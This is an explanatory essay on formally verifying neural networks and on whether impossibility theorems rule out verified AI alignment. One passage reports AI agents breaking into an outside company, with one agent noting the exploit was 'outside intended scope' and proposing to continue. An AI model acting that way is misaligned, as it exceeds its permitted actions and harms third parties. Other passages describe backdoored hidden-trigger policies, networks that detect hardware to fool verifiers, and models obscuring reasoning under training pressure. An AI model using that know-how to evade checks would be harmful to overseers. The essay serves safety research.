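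The proof depends on Sentence-BERT and on the collection of variants. If a user phrases the question in a way that falls outside the box, the theorem does not cover it. The box also contains points that correspond to no sentence, so no user could produce some of the 662 counterexamples if they are among those points. The theorem also does not cover the chatbot's reply. The small network only recognises the question, so a chatbot connected to it could still claim to be human.

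### A second network as part of the specification

*Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Xie, Kersting and Neider, 2022) starts from the difficulty of formally specifying what a stop sign looks like. A specification in terms of pixels would have to describe every position, angle and colour in which a stop sign can appear. Anyone who could write that description could program a stop-sign detector directly and wouldn't need to train a network.

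They let the specification contain a network of its own. Let f be the network that drives the car, and let g be a second network, trained only to detect stop signs. The property is that, for every image x,

g(x) = yes → f(x) = decelerate

A verifier treats the two networks as one larger calculation. Xie and colleagues extended an existing verifier, Marabou, to handle such properties without substantially changing its core.

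Their experiments used much simpler networks than a car would need. Some recognised handwritten digits, and others recognised ten kinds of German traffic sign in images shrunk to 16 by 16 pixels. No network had more than three hidden layers of 35 neurons. One experiment tested whether f gives an image a certain class whenever g detects that class. The verifier proved this for all the traffic-sign networks. For the digit networks, it found a counterexample in every case but one, where it ran out of time.

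The traffic-sign result is surprising because it covers every possible image of that size, including random noise. Xie and colleagues think the low resolution explains the result. A vacuity check would be useful here too, since the property also holds if g never outputs yes.

A digit counterexample, an image on which f and g disagree, may look like nothing a person would write. Xie and colleagues propose adding an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its input. It reproduces images poorly when they are unlike its training data, so the specification can require f to be right only on images that the autoencoder reproduces well, although the theorem then depends on the autoencoder too.

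All these guarantees are relative to g, a learned predicate that can be wrong. The greatest risk is that both networks fail to detect the same signs, because then f satisfies the property but the car does not stop. Xie and colleagues therefore recommend training g on different data from f, preferably with a different design. They also suggest that regulators or inspection bodies such as Germany's TÜV could supply specification networks. Such a network would be a legal standard that nobody could read, although anyone with access could test it.

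### Concepts inside the network

A network may label a picture "truck" because it detects wheels, or because most trucks in its training data were photographed on grey roads. Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024), in *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models*, developed a specification language that can express the difference. One example is

predict(truck) → wheels > ears

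This means that whenever the network predicts a truck, the concept "wheels" is more strongly present in its internal representation of the picture than the concept "ears".

Mangal and colleagues measure the strength of a concept using CLIP, a model trained on pictures with captions. CLIP turns pictures and text into vectors, which are lists of numbers, and the vectors for a picture and a suitable caption point in similar directions. They average the directions of several captions about wheels to get a direction for "wheels". The network under test has its own internal representation, z, so they fit a formula, Mz + d, that translates it into CLIP's. If the translated vector points more towards "wheels" than towards "ears", then wheels > ears is true. They demonstrated the method on ResNet, a standard image classifier, with ten classes of picture. The method scales well because the verifier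 works with the representations and does not have to reason about CLIP's image encoder.

A proof of this kind depends not only on the network but also on CLIP's associations between words and pictures, the fitted translation, and the range of inputs the engineer chose. The translation minimises the average error over a set of training images, so it can still be wrong for a particular picture.

Whether a picture "has" wheels in this language also depends on the list of concepts, because wheels must score higher than every other concept on it. If somebody adds "metallic", a truck that scores higher for "metallic" than for "wheels" no longer counts as having wheels. Mangal and colleagues normally avoid this by comparing a concept only with ones irrelevant to the picture, but a person has to decide which those are.

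### Proving that a model never says what it believes to be harmful

A hospital might want a guarantee that its assistant never tells a patient something that the assistant itself assesses as harmful. In the notation of the triage formula, for every statement s:

G(says(s) → ¬assessedHarmful(s))

The first predicate is easy to evaluate because the software can record every message. The second requires a reading of the model's internal state that is true exactly when the model assesses s as harmful, much as the concept method needs a direction for "wheels".

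According to *The Singapore Consensus*, researchers can sometimes determine what a model assesses to be true, and can then define dishonesty as stating something the model assesses as false. When they do not know what the model assesses to be true, if anything, honesty has no operational definition. The same goes for a model's assessments of harm.

Suppose researchers find a pattern of activity that predicts, on test data, whether the model will call a statement harmful. The pattern might track the model's own assessment, what most people would call harmful, or whether the statement mentions poison. These agree on ordinary examples but differ on unusual ones, which are the cases a proof is meant to cover. Any interpretation of the pattern would have to be correct for every input the theorem covers, and accuracy on a test set cannot establish that.

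Training a model until it satisfies the formula creates another difficulty. The model may stop making harmful statements, or it may start representing harm in a way the reading no longer detects, and the formula is true in both cases. *The Singapore Consensus* describes a similar risk with models that reason in words, which may learn to obscure their reasoning when training puts pressure on it. Asking the model for its assessment does not solve this problem, since its stated reasoning does not always match how it reached its answer.

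Even a perfect reading would miss harm caused by ignorance. An assistant that sends a patient home because it never learned the signs of a ruptured artery still satisfies the formula, since it does not assess its advice as harmful.

### Shorter proofs from an explanation of the network

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a network's internal parts produce its behaviour. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross et al., 2024) uses it to prove how often a small transformer correctly finds the largest number in a list.

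Suppose a model is trained to output the largest of four numbers, each from 0 to 63. There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible lists. Running the model on all of them would prove its exact accuracy, but this is infeasible for longer lists. An explanation of how the model works can shorten the proof. Suppose the model gives the most attention to the largest number and then copies that number to its output. A program can check how much more attention each number gets than each smaller one, which takes only a few thousand comparisons, and how reliably the model copies each number. Combining the results gives a minimum accuracy over all the lists.

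*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the general scheme, in which a verifier program V(θ, E) takes the network's weights θ and an explanation E, and returns a lower bound on the network's accuracy over a stated distribution of inputs. A poor explanation gives a low but still valid bound. This makes the method useful for grading explanations, and Gross and colleagues found that more faithful ones gave tighter bounds.

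The main obstacle is what Gross and colleagues call structureless errors, small leftover effects that the explanation does not cover. A proof has to assume that these errors all push towards the wrong answer at once. Suppose there are 100 of them, each shifting the result by at most 0.05, and the right answer leads by 2. In the worst case they add up to 5 and reverse the answer, so the proof fails. But if they pointed in random directions, they would typically add up to about 0.5 or less, and the model would almost always be right. Gross and colleagues suggest that future work might accept heuristic guarantees about typical cases, which would be weaker than proofs.

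"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" studies transformers that have a single layer and lack several components found in language models. Even for these, the paper could not shorten the part of the proof about copying by much. The models' task is to find the largest number in a list, which has an exact definition, so their accuracy is a mathematical fact. To prove how accurately a model exercises good clinical judgement, somebody would first have to supply the right answers.

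### Certificates based on samples

Since nobody can verify a large language model from the inside, some researchers treat it as a black box and draw statistical conclusions from its answers. They can then certify, for example, with 95% confidence, that the model answers at least 86% of questions from a given distribution correctly.

*Lumos* (2025) specifies such distributions precisely. One of its examples uses PrimeKG, a database that links drugs to diseases:

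1. Draw a drug.
2. Draw a disease that it treats, and another for which it is contraindicated, meaning that doctors should not give it to patients who have that disease.
3. Ask the model which drug treats the first disease and is contraindicated for the second.
4. Offer four options in random order, none of the three wrong ones being another correct answer, and include some background from the database.

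Suppose the model answers 900 of 1,000 such questions correctly. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent samples, says that with confidence 1 − δ the true rate is at least

900/1,000 − √(ln(1/δ) / (2 × 1,000))

For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and the square root is about 0.039, so the true rate is at least 86.1%. This holds for a model of any size because the calculation does not use the model's weights. The 95% means that if researchers repeated the random sampling and the calculation many times, the calculated minimum would be higher than the true rate at most one time in twenty.

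The choice of distribution matters more than the arithmetic, because the certificate covers only questions drawn from that distribution. A hospital has to judge whether those questions resemble its own. If every drug is equally likely to be drawn, a treatment for a rare disease counts as much as aspirin. Patients also describe symptoms rather than name diseases, and they do not offer four options. *Lumos* also specifies a certificate for counterfactual bias, which tests whether a model's answers change when the only change to a prompt is, for example, the group a person belongs to. Someone has to choose the prompts and decide which differences between answers count as bias.

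*Harnessing non-adversarial robustness in large language models* (2026) certifies individual examples. It measures the margin by which the model scores the right answer above the others, then estimates how much random changes to the example shift that margin. It certifies the example if the margin is large enough compared with the shift. Suppose the margin is 3, and random changes reduce it by 1 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The answer changes only if the reduction reaches 3, which is four standard deviations above the average. By Chebyshev's inequality, this happens for at most 1/4², or one in 16, of the changed versions. In the paper's experiments, ordinary models qualified for certificates on some tasks, but only to a limited extent.

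The one-in-16 figure applies to changes drawn at random from a stated distribution. A person who wants the wrong answer can search for a change that produces it, and the certificate does not limit how often that search succeeds.

Certificates often depend on other models too. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) attaches machine-checked proofs to systems built around language models, but states that every certificate depends on machine-learning components or human judgements that the proof does not cover. For example, one certificate measures how much a result changes when a question is paraphrased. If the paraphrasing model is poor, a correct measurement can still mislead. The paper claims that certificates make errors easier to locate and reproduce.

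### Replacing the network with verified code

An engineer can also extract the algorithm that the network has learned, write it as an ordinary program, prove that the program meets its specification, and use the program instead of the network. *The Singapore Consensus* lists this among several approaches to building systems that are safe by design.

Finding the largest number in a list is the ideal case for verifying a program extracted from a network instead of the network itself. Gross and colleagues had to work hard to prove a lower bound on a transformer's accuracy at this task. A short loop does it perfectly, and a proof assistant can confirm that the loop's result is in the list and that nothing in the list is larger. The proof is about the program, so an error in the extraction can make the program less useful but cannot make a proved property false.

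The method works only for skills that somebody can write as code. *The Singapore Consensus* gives the example of a physicist who can program a rule for steering a rocket but not the way she recognises her mother. A system limited to such code therefore loses some of the network's abilities. *The Singapore Consensus* treats this loss as a form of capability reduction, and so potentially a safety measure in itself.

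The triage assistant has both kinds of skill. If a network has learned to use heart rate, blood pressure and waiting time to decide when to page a doctor, engineers may be able to turn what it learned into a few dozen lines of code that clinicians can read and a verifier can check. Recognising a possible stroke from a patient's message is more like recognising a face, so that skill would probably remain in a network, and the verified code would depend on the network's output.

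### Exact arithmetic and real machines

The proof about the two-neuron network used exact arithmetic, but computers round their results. In the common 32-bit floating-point format, 100,000,000 + 1 comes out as 100,000,000, because the format has no room for the last digit. So (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. The result depends on the order of the additions, which can differ between processors or software libraries.

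This does no harm for the two-neuron network, because the proved limit is 0.5, the label changes at 0.6, and rounding errors in such a small calculation are less than a millionth. The difference can matter in larger networks. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) took a trained network that a verifier had reported as robust and searched efficiently for inputs that disproved this result. They also built networks that caused another kind of verifier to report false results.

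Some verifiers account for rounding in their own calculations, so that their limits contain the output of the exact network. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) show in *No Soundness in the Real World* that this theoretical soundness does not guarantee practical soundness, which means correct limits on what the deployed network computes. They built networks that detect features of the machine they run on, such as the order and precision of its additions, and change their behaviour accordingly. All the verifiers they tested were vulnerable.

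As the sum above shows, a neuron can give 0 on one machine and 1 on another, so it can act as a switch. A dishonest supplier could sell the hospital a network that behaves well in exact arithmetic, and so passes verification, but ignores certain patients on the hospital's own processors. Nobody is likely to build such a switch by accident, so this matters most to buyers who do not trust the seller. Szász and colleagues argue that practical soundness is significantly harder to compute. The buyer can reduce the risk by specifying the exact software, hardware and order of operations, and requiring a proof for that configuration, but the proof may no longer hold after the next software update.

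The organisers of the 2026 competition faced a milder version of the problem, because a counterexample very close to the boundary can be valid on one machine and invalid on another. They now run every submitted counterexample on one fixed version of the software. If the output misses the boundary by no more than 0.0001, the tool that submitted the counterexample keeps its points, but the counterexample does not count against a rival that claimed a proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the verdicts reproducible but does not settle which answer is correct on every machine.

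## Do impossibility theorems rule out verified alignment?

Even the best network verifiers struggle with small transformers. Faster tools may change that, but several recent papers argue that no tool could ever certify a highly capable AI system as aligned, meaning that it acts as people intend. Most of the theorems behind this argument are sound, and some are decades old. The papers tend to run together three different claims, however:

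- **No algorithm decides every system.** Any general procedure for telling aligned programs from misaligned ones fails on some program.
- **The worst cases are costly.** A correct procedure exists for some class of systems, but for some members of that class it would take longer than anyone can wait.
- **No finite text captures the target.** However long a specification is, it leaves out part of what people mean by harm or good judgement.

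The theorems about algorithms and the resources they require all start from an exact specification. They therefore cannot show that an exact specification is impossible, even one that needs a perfect formal definition of harm.

### Rice's theorem and the triage assistant

The claim about algorithms rests mainly on a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) applies it to AI. The paper defines an alignment property as a set P of input–output behaviours that count as safe. P is non-trivial if it contains the behaviour of some programs but not all. A universal alignment verifier is an algorithm that correctly decides, for any program, whether its behaviour belongs to P.

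Rice's theorem implies that no such verifier exists for any non-trivial P. The proof uses the halting problem. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can decide, for every program X and input w, whether X eventually stops when it runs on w. If a universal alignment verifier existed, it would provide such an algorithm:

1. Take any program X and input w, and a triage assistant Q that behaves safely.
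2. Write a new assistant that first runs X on w and then, if X stops, does exactly what Q does.
3. If X stops, the new assistant gives the same answers as Q, so it is safe. If X never stops, the new assistant never answers anyone, which is unsafe.
4. The verifier's verdict on the new assistant therefore reveals whether X stops.

For a pure prohibition, such as "never remove a patient from the queue without a doctor's approval", an assistant that does nothing is safe, so the proof uses an unsafe assistant in place of Q. The new assistant is then unsafe exactly when X stops.

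Suppose X searches for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes. Mathematicians have looked for one since the eighteenth century and still don't know whether one exists. Nobody knows, then, whether the new assistant would ever start work, but no hospital would buy an assistant with that uncertainty.

### Rejecting what nobody can verify

The theorem rules out a single procedure that is right about every program. It allows proofs about any number of particular programs, and engineers can choose which program to build. The hospital could require a timer that ends any calculation after one second and pages a doctor. The assistant would then page a doctor whether or not X would ever have stopped, so the proof wouldn't need to settle the question about primes.

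Engineers can also use a sound but incomplete verifier, which sometimes fails to approve a good program. The Rust compiler, for example, rejects some programs that would never cause a memory error, because its rules are too simple to show that they are safe, and the programmer then rewrites them. Gumbau Mezquita notes that Rice's theorem concerns only what a program does, so properties of how it is written can be decidable. Rust's rules concern how a program is written, and they are strict enough to guarantee something about its behaviour.

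The same reply applies to an earlier result by Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues, "Superintelligence cannot be contained" (2021). Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, summarises it as a proof that, for sufficiently expressive systems, no algorithm can decide at runtime whether an action will cause harm. A containment system does not have to decide this for every action, because it can block any action it cannot show to be harmless. It will then block some harmless actions too.

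Gumbau Mezquita treats this loss as the real issue. Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that any consistent formal framework rich enough for arithmetic cannot prove some true statements, so some safe systems may have no proof of safety. If an AI must attach a proof to every action, it cannot take a safe action whose proof is too long for the checker. None of the theorems establishes the size of this loss, which could be small for a triage assistant and ruinous for a system meant to do original science.

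Real computers have finite memory, while Rice's theorem is about machines with no memory limit, so Melo and colleagues argued in 2025 that restricting AI to finite machines that are guaranteed to halt removes the undecidability. Gumbau Mezquita concedes that exhaustive search can, in principle, settle the question for any one fixed finite system, but objects that a guarantee should hold across all finite hardware configurations, and that a theorem Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 makes this undecidable. A verifier can check configurations of size 1, 2, 3 and so on, and will eventually find a violation if one exists, but if there is none it may search for ever.

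This objection assumes that configurations can be of unlimited size. If the hospital's computers will never have more than some fixed amount of memory, the number of configurations is finite and the question is decidable, though the search may still be too long to be practical. Gumbau Mezquita compares it with chess, which has about 10⁴⁴ positions, far too many to examine. Even so, a chess player can often prove that a particular position leads to a forced checkmate in two moves without examining the rest of the game.

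### Systems that rewrite themselves

A safe AI system that modifies its own code might become unsafe. Gumbau Mezquita models this with a rule Φ that turns each program into its successor, and proves that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the program and its successor are either both safe or both unsafe. The theorem assumes that Φ turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one. It also assumes that programs with the same behaviour always have successors with the same behaviour, a strange condition for systems that edit their own code.

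This does not imply, as the paper concludes, that lasting certification is available only for a system that has stopped changing what it computes. Suppose the triage assistant rewrites the wording of its replies every night, while separate verified code, which it cannot edit, does the paging. The assistant's behaviour never stops changing, but if the paging rule holds today and no rewrite can affect it, the rule holds after every rewrite, even if the same Φ would break some other program. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that limiting the permitted changes can take a system outside the theorem, though it also reduces the system's capacity for self-improvement.

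### How hard the hard cases are

Even when a correct algorithm exists, it may be too slow. Computer scientists sort problems into classes by how the time or memory they require grows with input size.

| System | Question | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Network of ReLU neurons | Does any input in a given region break a simple limit on the output? | NP-complete |
| Policy with yes-or-no inputs | Is the policy safe on every input? | coNP-complete |
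| Transformer with unique hard attention | Does the transformer accept any text, of any length? | EXPSPACE-complete |
| Any program | Does its behaviour have a given non-trivial property? | Undecidable |

A problem is in NP if anyone can quickly check a proposed solution, such as an input that breaks the limit. NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, and nearly all experts believe that no algorithm solves every case of them in polynomial time (time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size). The matching coNP-complete problems require showing that no solution exists, for example that no input breaks the limit.

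ReLU networks are hard to verify because their neurons can act as logic gates. If x and y are each 0 or 1, then max(0, x + y − 1) is 1 only when both are 1, so this neuron computes "and". "Or" and "not" are just as simple to build, and a few more neurons can exclude values between 0 and 1. A network can therefore represent any logical formula, and finding an input that gives the output 1 means finding values that make the formula true. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues published the result that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, along with a verifier that still handled useful cases.

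*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) uses a similar construction for AI policies. It turns a logical formula into a policy that is safe on every input exactly when the formula is true under every assignment. An efficient safety verifier could therefore also efficiently decide whether a formula is always true, which is a coNP-complete problem.

Transformers can be much harder. Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025), in *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, study simplified transformers in which each position in a text takes information from only one other position, the one with the highest score. They build a small transformer that accepts only texts that list binary numbers in order, from 0000, 0001, 0010 and so on up to 1111, with a marker after each. At each marker, it looks back to the previous marker and checks that the number has gone up by one.

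If the numbers have N binary digits, the shortest text the transformer accepts contains 2^N of them. Bergsträßer and colleagues then treat such lists as the rows of a grid and have the transformer also compare each entry with the one above it. A transformer of modest size can then accept only texts of at least 2^(2^N) symbols. For N = 10, that is more than 10³⁰⁸ symbols, while the observable universe has about 10⁸⁰ atoms. A verifier that has to prove that a transformer accepts no text must account for texts this long. Deciding whether two of these transformers always agree is equally hard, which matters for proving that an update did not change a transformer's behavior.

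No patient will send a message of 10³⁰⁸ symbols. If the hospital limits messages to a few thousand words, anyone can check a proposed violation by running the transformer once, so the search for one drops from EXPSPACE to NP. NP problems are still hard in the worst case, but network verifiers are already applied to problems of this kind. Bergsträßer and colleagues also find a restricted class of transformers with lower worst-case complexity, and suggest looking for other classes that cannot encode large counters. They leave open how far their compactness results extend to the softmax attention that language models use, which blends information from many positions.

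### Worst-case inputs and worst-case systems

Yao defends worst-case analysis by arguing that a capable AI with the wrong goals would search for the rare situations in which its safeguards fail. That is a good reason to want a proof that covers every input to the system in use. But the complexity theorems are about the worst case over systems. They show only that some networks are hard to verify, and an AI that searches for rare inputs is not necessarily one of them. In the 2026 competition, the winning verifier settled most of the questions, although the organisers chose ones that tools had some chance of answering.

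Hard cases can be built on purpose. Yao describes a policy whose harmful behaviour depends on a secret key, so that finding the trigger is as hard as breaking a cipher. Großmann reports a related result by Ball and colleagues, who constructed language models for which no efficient filter can tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. A hospital that buys a model with a hidden trigger like Yao's could not find the trigger by inspecting the model. A monitor on tool calls can work without finding the trigger, because it checks the resulting action, such as removing a patient from the queue. It would not catch bad advice in the text of a reply.

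Relaxing the standard of proof also helps, more than *The Alignment Trap* suggests. Yao claims that verification stays intractable when people tolerate a small error rate ε. But the theorem requires ε to be smaller than the lowest nonzero error rate the policy could have, so a policy meets the requirement only if it makes no errors. Yao treats one error in a billion as a realistic requirement, because a system making 1,000 decisions a second would then fail about every 11.6 days. Yao argues that this tolerance falls within the intractable range for any sufficiently complex system.

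The calculation shows instead that, at a fixed error tolerance, the theorem stops applying as the number of inputs grows. Suppose every combination of yes-or-no inputs is equally likely. With 20 inputs there are about a million combinations, so a tolerance of one in a billion allows no errors and the theorem applies. With 100 inputs there are about 10³⁰ combinations, so the same tolerance allows about 10²¹ errors and the theorem no longer applies. About three billion random tests without a failure would then give 95% confidence that the error rate is below one in a billion. That is a lot of testing, but the number of tests does not grow with the number of inputs. As with the certificates for language models, the result would cover random inputs but not those an attacker chooses.

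*The Alignment Trap* also claims that safe networks occupy zero volume in the space of possible parameter settings, so training will almost never find one. The two-neuron network from the previous section is a counterexample. Its output never exceeds 0.5 and the limit was 0.6, so it stays safe if each weight changes by up to a thousandth. The safe settings around it therefore fill a region with positive volume.

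### A single question at 0.05

Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, combines the complexity results with an argument about evidence. The paper derives a trilemma: no verifier can be sound, complete (it never rejects an aligned system) and tractable (it finishes in polynomial time). Any two of the three are possible together:

| Property given up | Example of such a verifier |
|---|---|
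| Tractability | A solver that, if necessary, tries every combination of neurons switched on and off |
| Completeness | A bounding method that reports "not proved" when its limits are too loose |
| Soundness | A program that calls every system aligned |

For ReLU networks, the trilemma already follows from NP-completeness if NP-complete problems have no polynomial-time algorithm, as most experts believe. Agarwal claims that the trilemma would hold even if they had one, because a tractable verifier can try only finitely many inputs, and an aligned and a misaligned system might give the same outputs for all of them.

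The paper's example is a family of systems that take a number x between 0 and 1 and output 1 if x exceeds a threshold θ, and 0 otherwise. A system counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. Systems with θ = 0.04 and θ = 0.06 give the same output except when x lies between those values, so tests at 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and so on cannot distinguish the aligned system from the misaligned one.

But a verifier that knows the specification can test x = 0.05. The system with θ = 0.04 outputs 1 and the system with θ = 0.06 outputs 0. This one test decides every case except θ = 0.05. A verifier can also read θ and compare it with 0.05 without running any tests, a method that is sound, complete and instant. Agarwal's definition gives the verifier the system itself as input, but the proof assumes that the verdict depends only on the system's answers to test questions. Network verifiers don't depend on such answers.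 The proof about the two-neuron network covered every x from −1 to 1 without running the network on any of them.

The argument does hold for testing from outside, because no finite set of questions can guarantee how an unknown program will answer the rest. Gumbau Mezquita relies on the same restriction to argue that one AI cannot reliably supervise another, since a weaker supervisor has blind spots and one strong enough to have none is itself unverifiable. In that theorem, the supervisors with blind spots see only the system's behaviour on a limited set of inputs. A small proof checker can catch every invalid step in a proof, even though it is much weaker than the system that wrote the proof.

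Agarwal also argues that Rice's theorem has limited application. Language models with a fixed context window and finite numerical precision are not Turing-complete, meaning they cannot run every possible program, so the relevant barrier for them is NP-hardness. An agent that can write code and run it on a computer with plenty of storage comes closer to the machines Rice's theorem covers, unless its operator limits what that code may do.

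### Can a finite text capture harm?

The best mathematical support for the claim about finite texts is a counting argument. If there are infinitely many possible cases, there are more ways to assign verdicts to them than there are finite texts, by the same reasoning that shows there are more real numbers than whole numbers. Almost all possible targets therefore have no finite specification. This does not show that harm is one of them, because a target can cover infinitely many cases and still be specified in one sentence, such as "page a doctor in every case."

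If there are finitely many cases, such as all messages of up to a thousand characters, a table of verdicts can specify any definite target exactly. The table would be far too long to write, so the practical question is whether a shorter text could do the same. Young's inequality about ambiguous concepts does not help answer this question because, as an earlier section explained, it comes close to assuming its conclusion.

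Yao argues that safety rules contain more information than any feasible network can store, because laws and taboos are numerous, arbitrary and hard to compress. Yao only sketches a proof and estimates neither quantity. A network with a billion 16-bit parameters can hold up to two gigabytes, or the text of roughly two thousand long books, and the largest models are far bigger. The paper's "Enumeration Paradox" is that people use machine learning because they cannot list all the rules, yet training a safe system requires examples that only a complete list could supply. But people learn many rules from examples without anyone having listed them. They also make mistakes, so the paradox is a fair objection to anyone who promises perfection from training alone.

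In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2025) argues on philosophical grounds that no fixed specification of values is sufficient for AI systems that grow more capable and autonomous. Each of the argument's three premises supports a narrower claim than that conclusion.

**Facts about choices do not determine what is right.** This is David Hume's gap between "is" and "ought". A person who prefers one answer to another may be expressing a moral conviction, a whim or a misunderstanding, and the data look the same in each case, which is a serious problem for anyone who wants to learn values from behaviour alone. But a hospital that forbids its AI assistant to discharge patients without a doctor's approval is setting a norm, not inferring one from data, and the question is whether it has the authority to do so.

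**Values conflict and have no common scale.** If liberty and safety cannot be measured against each other, as Isaiah Berlin held, no single score can rank every outcome. But a formal specification does not need such a ranking, because it can forbid a few outcomes and leave the rest open. Spizzirri replies that the system must still choose one action, and so must weigh the values somehow. That is true. A proof would show that the system chose no forbidden action, but not that it weighed the values well.

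**Deployment changes what a specification's words mean.** Spizzirri imagines an assistant that must obtain consent. Users come to trust it, partly because trusting users are easier to assist, and they approve things they would once have refused. The assistant has the explicit approval that the original specification requires, but nobody had thought to distinguish explicit approval from approval free of manipulation. This is Waismann's open texture, with the added difficulty that the machine produces the unforeseen cases. The example is good evidence that a fixed specification will eventually need revision.

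Institutions revise their rules, and an engineer can rerun a proof after each revision. Spizzirri objects that each update only replaces one frozen specification with "a fresher dead snapshot", and wants values that develop continuously through interaction. A specification has to stay fixed while someone checks a proof against it, so this proposal would leave little to verify. But Spizzirri does not prove that periodic revision must fail, and acknowledges that some fixed specification not yet conceived might avoid the problem. Spizzirri also accepts that fixed specifications are often adequate for tools with a bounded task and outside monitoring, which is what the triage assistant is meant to be.

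### Großmann's case and its concession

Großmann makes the broadest recent case against the idea that engineers can verify alignment once and for all. He argues that human values do not define a single stable target, that nobody can guarantee a system will meet a target in every situation where people use it, and that a society of aligned systems could still go badly wrong. He concedes that narrow, well-specified objectives are achievable under restricted conditions, and that the complexity results do not make every system or property hard to verify.

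Großmann discusses a target for an AI that helps a drug company optimise how two proteins bind. The work looks harmless, but a pathogen that relies on a similar interaction may emerge later, and the same capability could then help someone do harm. No specification could have mentioned a pathogen that did not yet exist. This counts against guarantees about consequences, but not against rules about conduct. Großmann recommends judging a system by a target fixed in advance, as negligence law judges people by what they could have known at the time.

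An AI system can also violate a requirement that is clear. Großmann cites METR's investigation of the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. One agent noted that the exploit was "outside intended scope" and that its peers were doing it anyway, and proposed to continue. "Do not attack outside systems" was clear enough in that case, and it is close to the narrow kind of target that Großmann accepts engineers can specify.

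Großmann relies on the theorems by Agarwal, Yao, and Bergsträßer and colleagues for his argument about guarantees. Like Yao, he argues that worst-case analysis is appropriate because a guarantee must hold in rare cases too. This again confuses rare inputs to a system with systems that are hard to verify. His argument about scale is better. An assistant that fails once in a million conversations and holds a hundred million a day fails a hundred times a day. This affects any guarantee that allows a small error rate, including the probabilistic ones that people propose as a way around the theorems.

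Großmann's most distinctive argument is that individually aligned systems can behave badly as a group. He cites Shen and colleagues, who built organisations of agents from models trained to follow Anthropic's written principles for its model Claude. The organisations met business goals more effectively than single agents but scored worse on ethics. Großmann acknowledges that none of the studies he cites on groups of agents shows that the individual agents were perfectly aligned.

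Only some properties that hold for each system separately also hold for a group of them. If ten triage assistants each obey the rule against removing patients without a doctor's approval, no patient leaves any of their queues without approval. But if each assistant pages a doctor at most once a minute, the ten together can still page the same doctor ten times a minute. An engineer can verify a limit for the whole group by modelling all ten assistants together. It is much harder to model how doctors will respond after months of such pages, or what patients will do once they learn which words get a doctor's attention.

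## How much does a specification gap take away from a claim of guaranteed safety?

The impossibility results do not rule out proofs about particular systems. Guaranteed safe AI is a research programme that aims to provide such proofs for AI systems powerful enough to do serious damage. Dalrymple and colleagues, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, defined the programme in 2024.

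### Levels of specification and levels of proof

Under their definition, a guaranteed safe system has a quantitative guarantee based on a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The guarantee can be a proof that the system never violates the specification, an upper limit on the probability that it does, or an estimate of that limit that becomes accurate as computing time increases. The world model has to cover every future effect that matters to the specification and, where it can, should include too many possibilities rather than too few.

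The programme needs a world model because many of the properties it aims to verify concern outcomes. A verifier can check a chatbot's answer against a list of banned phrases without one, but to establish that the answer will not hurt anyone, it needs a description of what people do with advice and what happens to them afterwards.

Dalrymple and colleagues think testing alone is inadequate. They point out that users got around ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its release, despite months of detailed evaluation. They also compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but a better theory of structures later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. The comparison is a stronger argument for better theory than for proof, because bridge engineers calculate loads and add a safety margin without proving that the bridge will stand.

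They rank specifications from 0 to 7 by how much safety each kind would give if it worked. Applied to the triage assistant, the scale looks like this:

| Level | Kind of specification | What it might be for the triage assistant |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None |
| 1 | Human judges use their intuitions and preferences | Clinicians read the assistant's conversations and approve them |
| 2 | Natural language, interpreted by a black-box AI | "Escalate promptly", with a language model as judge |
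| 3 | Hand-written formulas for limited properties | A page within ten minutes of a high warning score |
| 4 | Logic that uses neural networks to recognise human concepts | A page within ten minutes of a message that a classifier flags |
| 5 | Parts that AI writes and people audit | AI-drafted rules for each symptom, all checked by clinicians |
| 6 | Hand-written formulas for comprehensive properties | A full formal account of safe triage |
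| 7 | Everything humans might want, in all contexts | The same, for every hospital, patient and purpose |

Fuzzy targets fit easily at level 1, where clinicians can recognise good care without defining it, but a verifier has no formula to prove. At level 3 the hospital replaces "danger" with a score, and at level 4 with a network's output, so the theorem is about the score or the network. Level 5 suits targets that divide into parts a person can check. Level 6 would require someone to write down what safe triage is. At level 7 the specification would also have to cover people who want incompatible things.

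Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that "harm" is a vague predicate and see similar problems with lying and with following instructions. One of their eight sample applications is a medical agent whose specification requires "precise and effective treatment recommendations". This is still a normative target, about as far from a formula as the hospital's original instruction.

A separate scale ranks verifiers from 0 to 10:

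| Level | What the verifier provides |
|---|---|
| 0 | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1–3 | Tests, which are improvised at level 1, standardised at level 2 and randomly varied at level 3 |
| 4–5 | Automated searches for failures, which at level 5 also use the system's internal states |
| 6–7 | Searches that would cover every input if they ran for ever; level 7 concentrates on likely failures first |
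| 8 | As level 7, with a known limit on what remains uncovered after a finite time |
| 9 | A sound upper bound on the probability of failure, which is zero for a formal proof |
| 10 | As level 9, with a proof short enough for people to read and check |

Strong guarantees require a verifier at level 8 or above, but a better verifier does not make up for a weak specification. The assistant that escalated every flagged message had a level 9 proof and a level 4 specification. It missed 50 emergencies in a million messages, and would have missed the same 50 with a level 10 proof.

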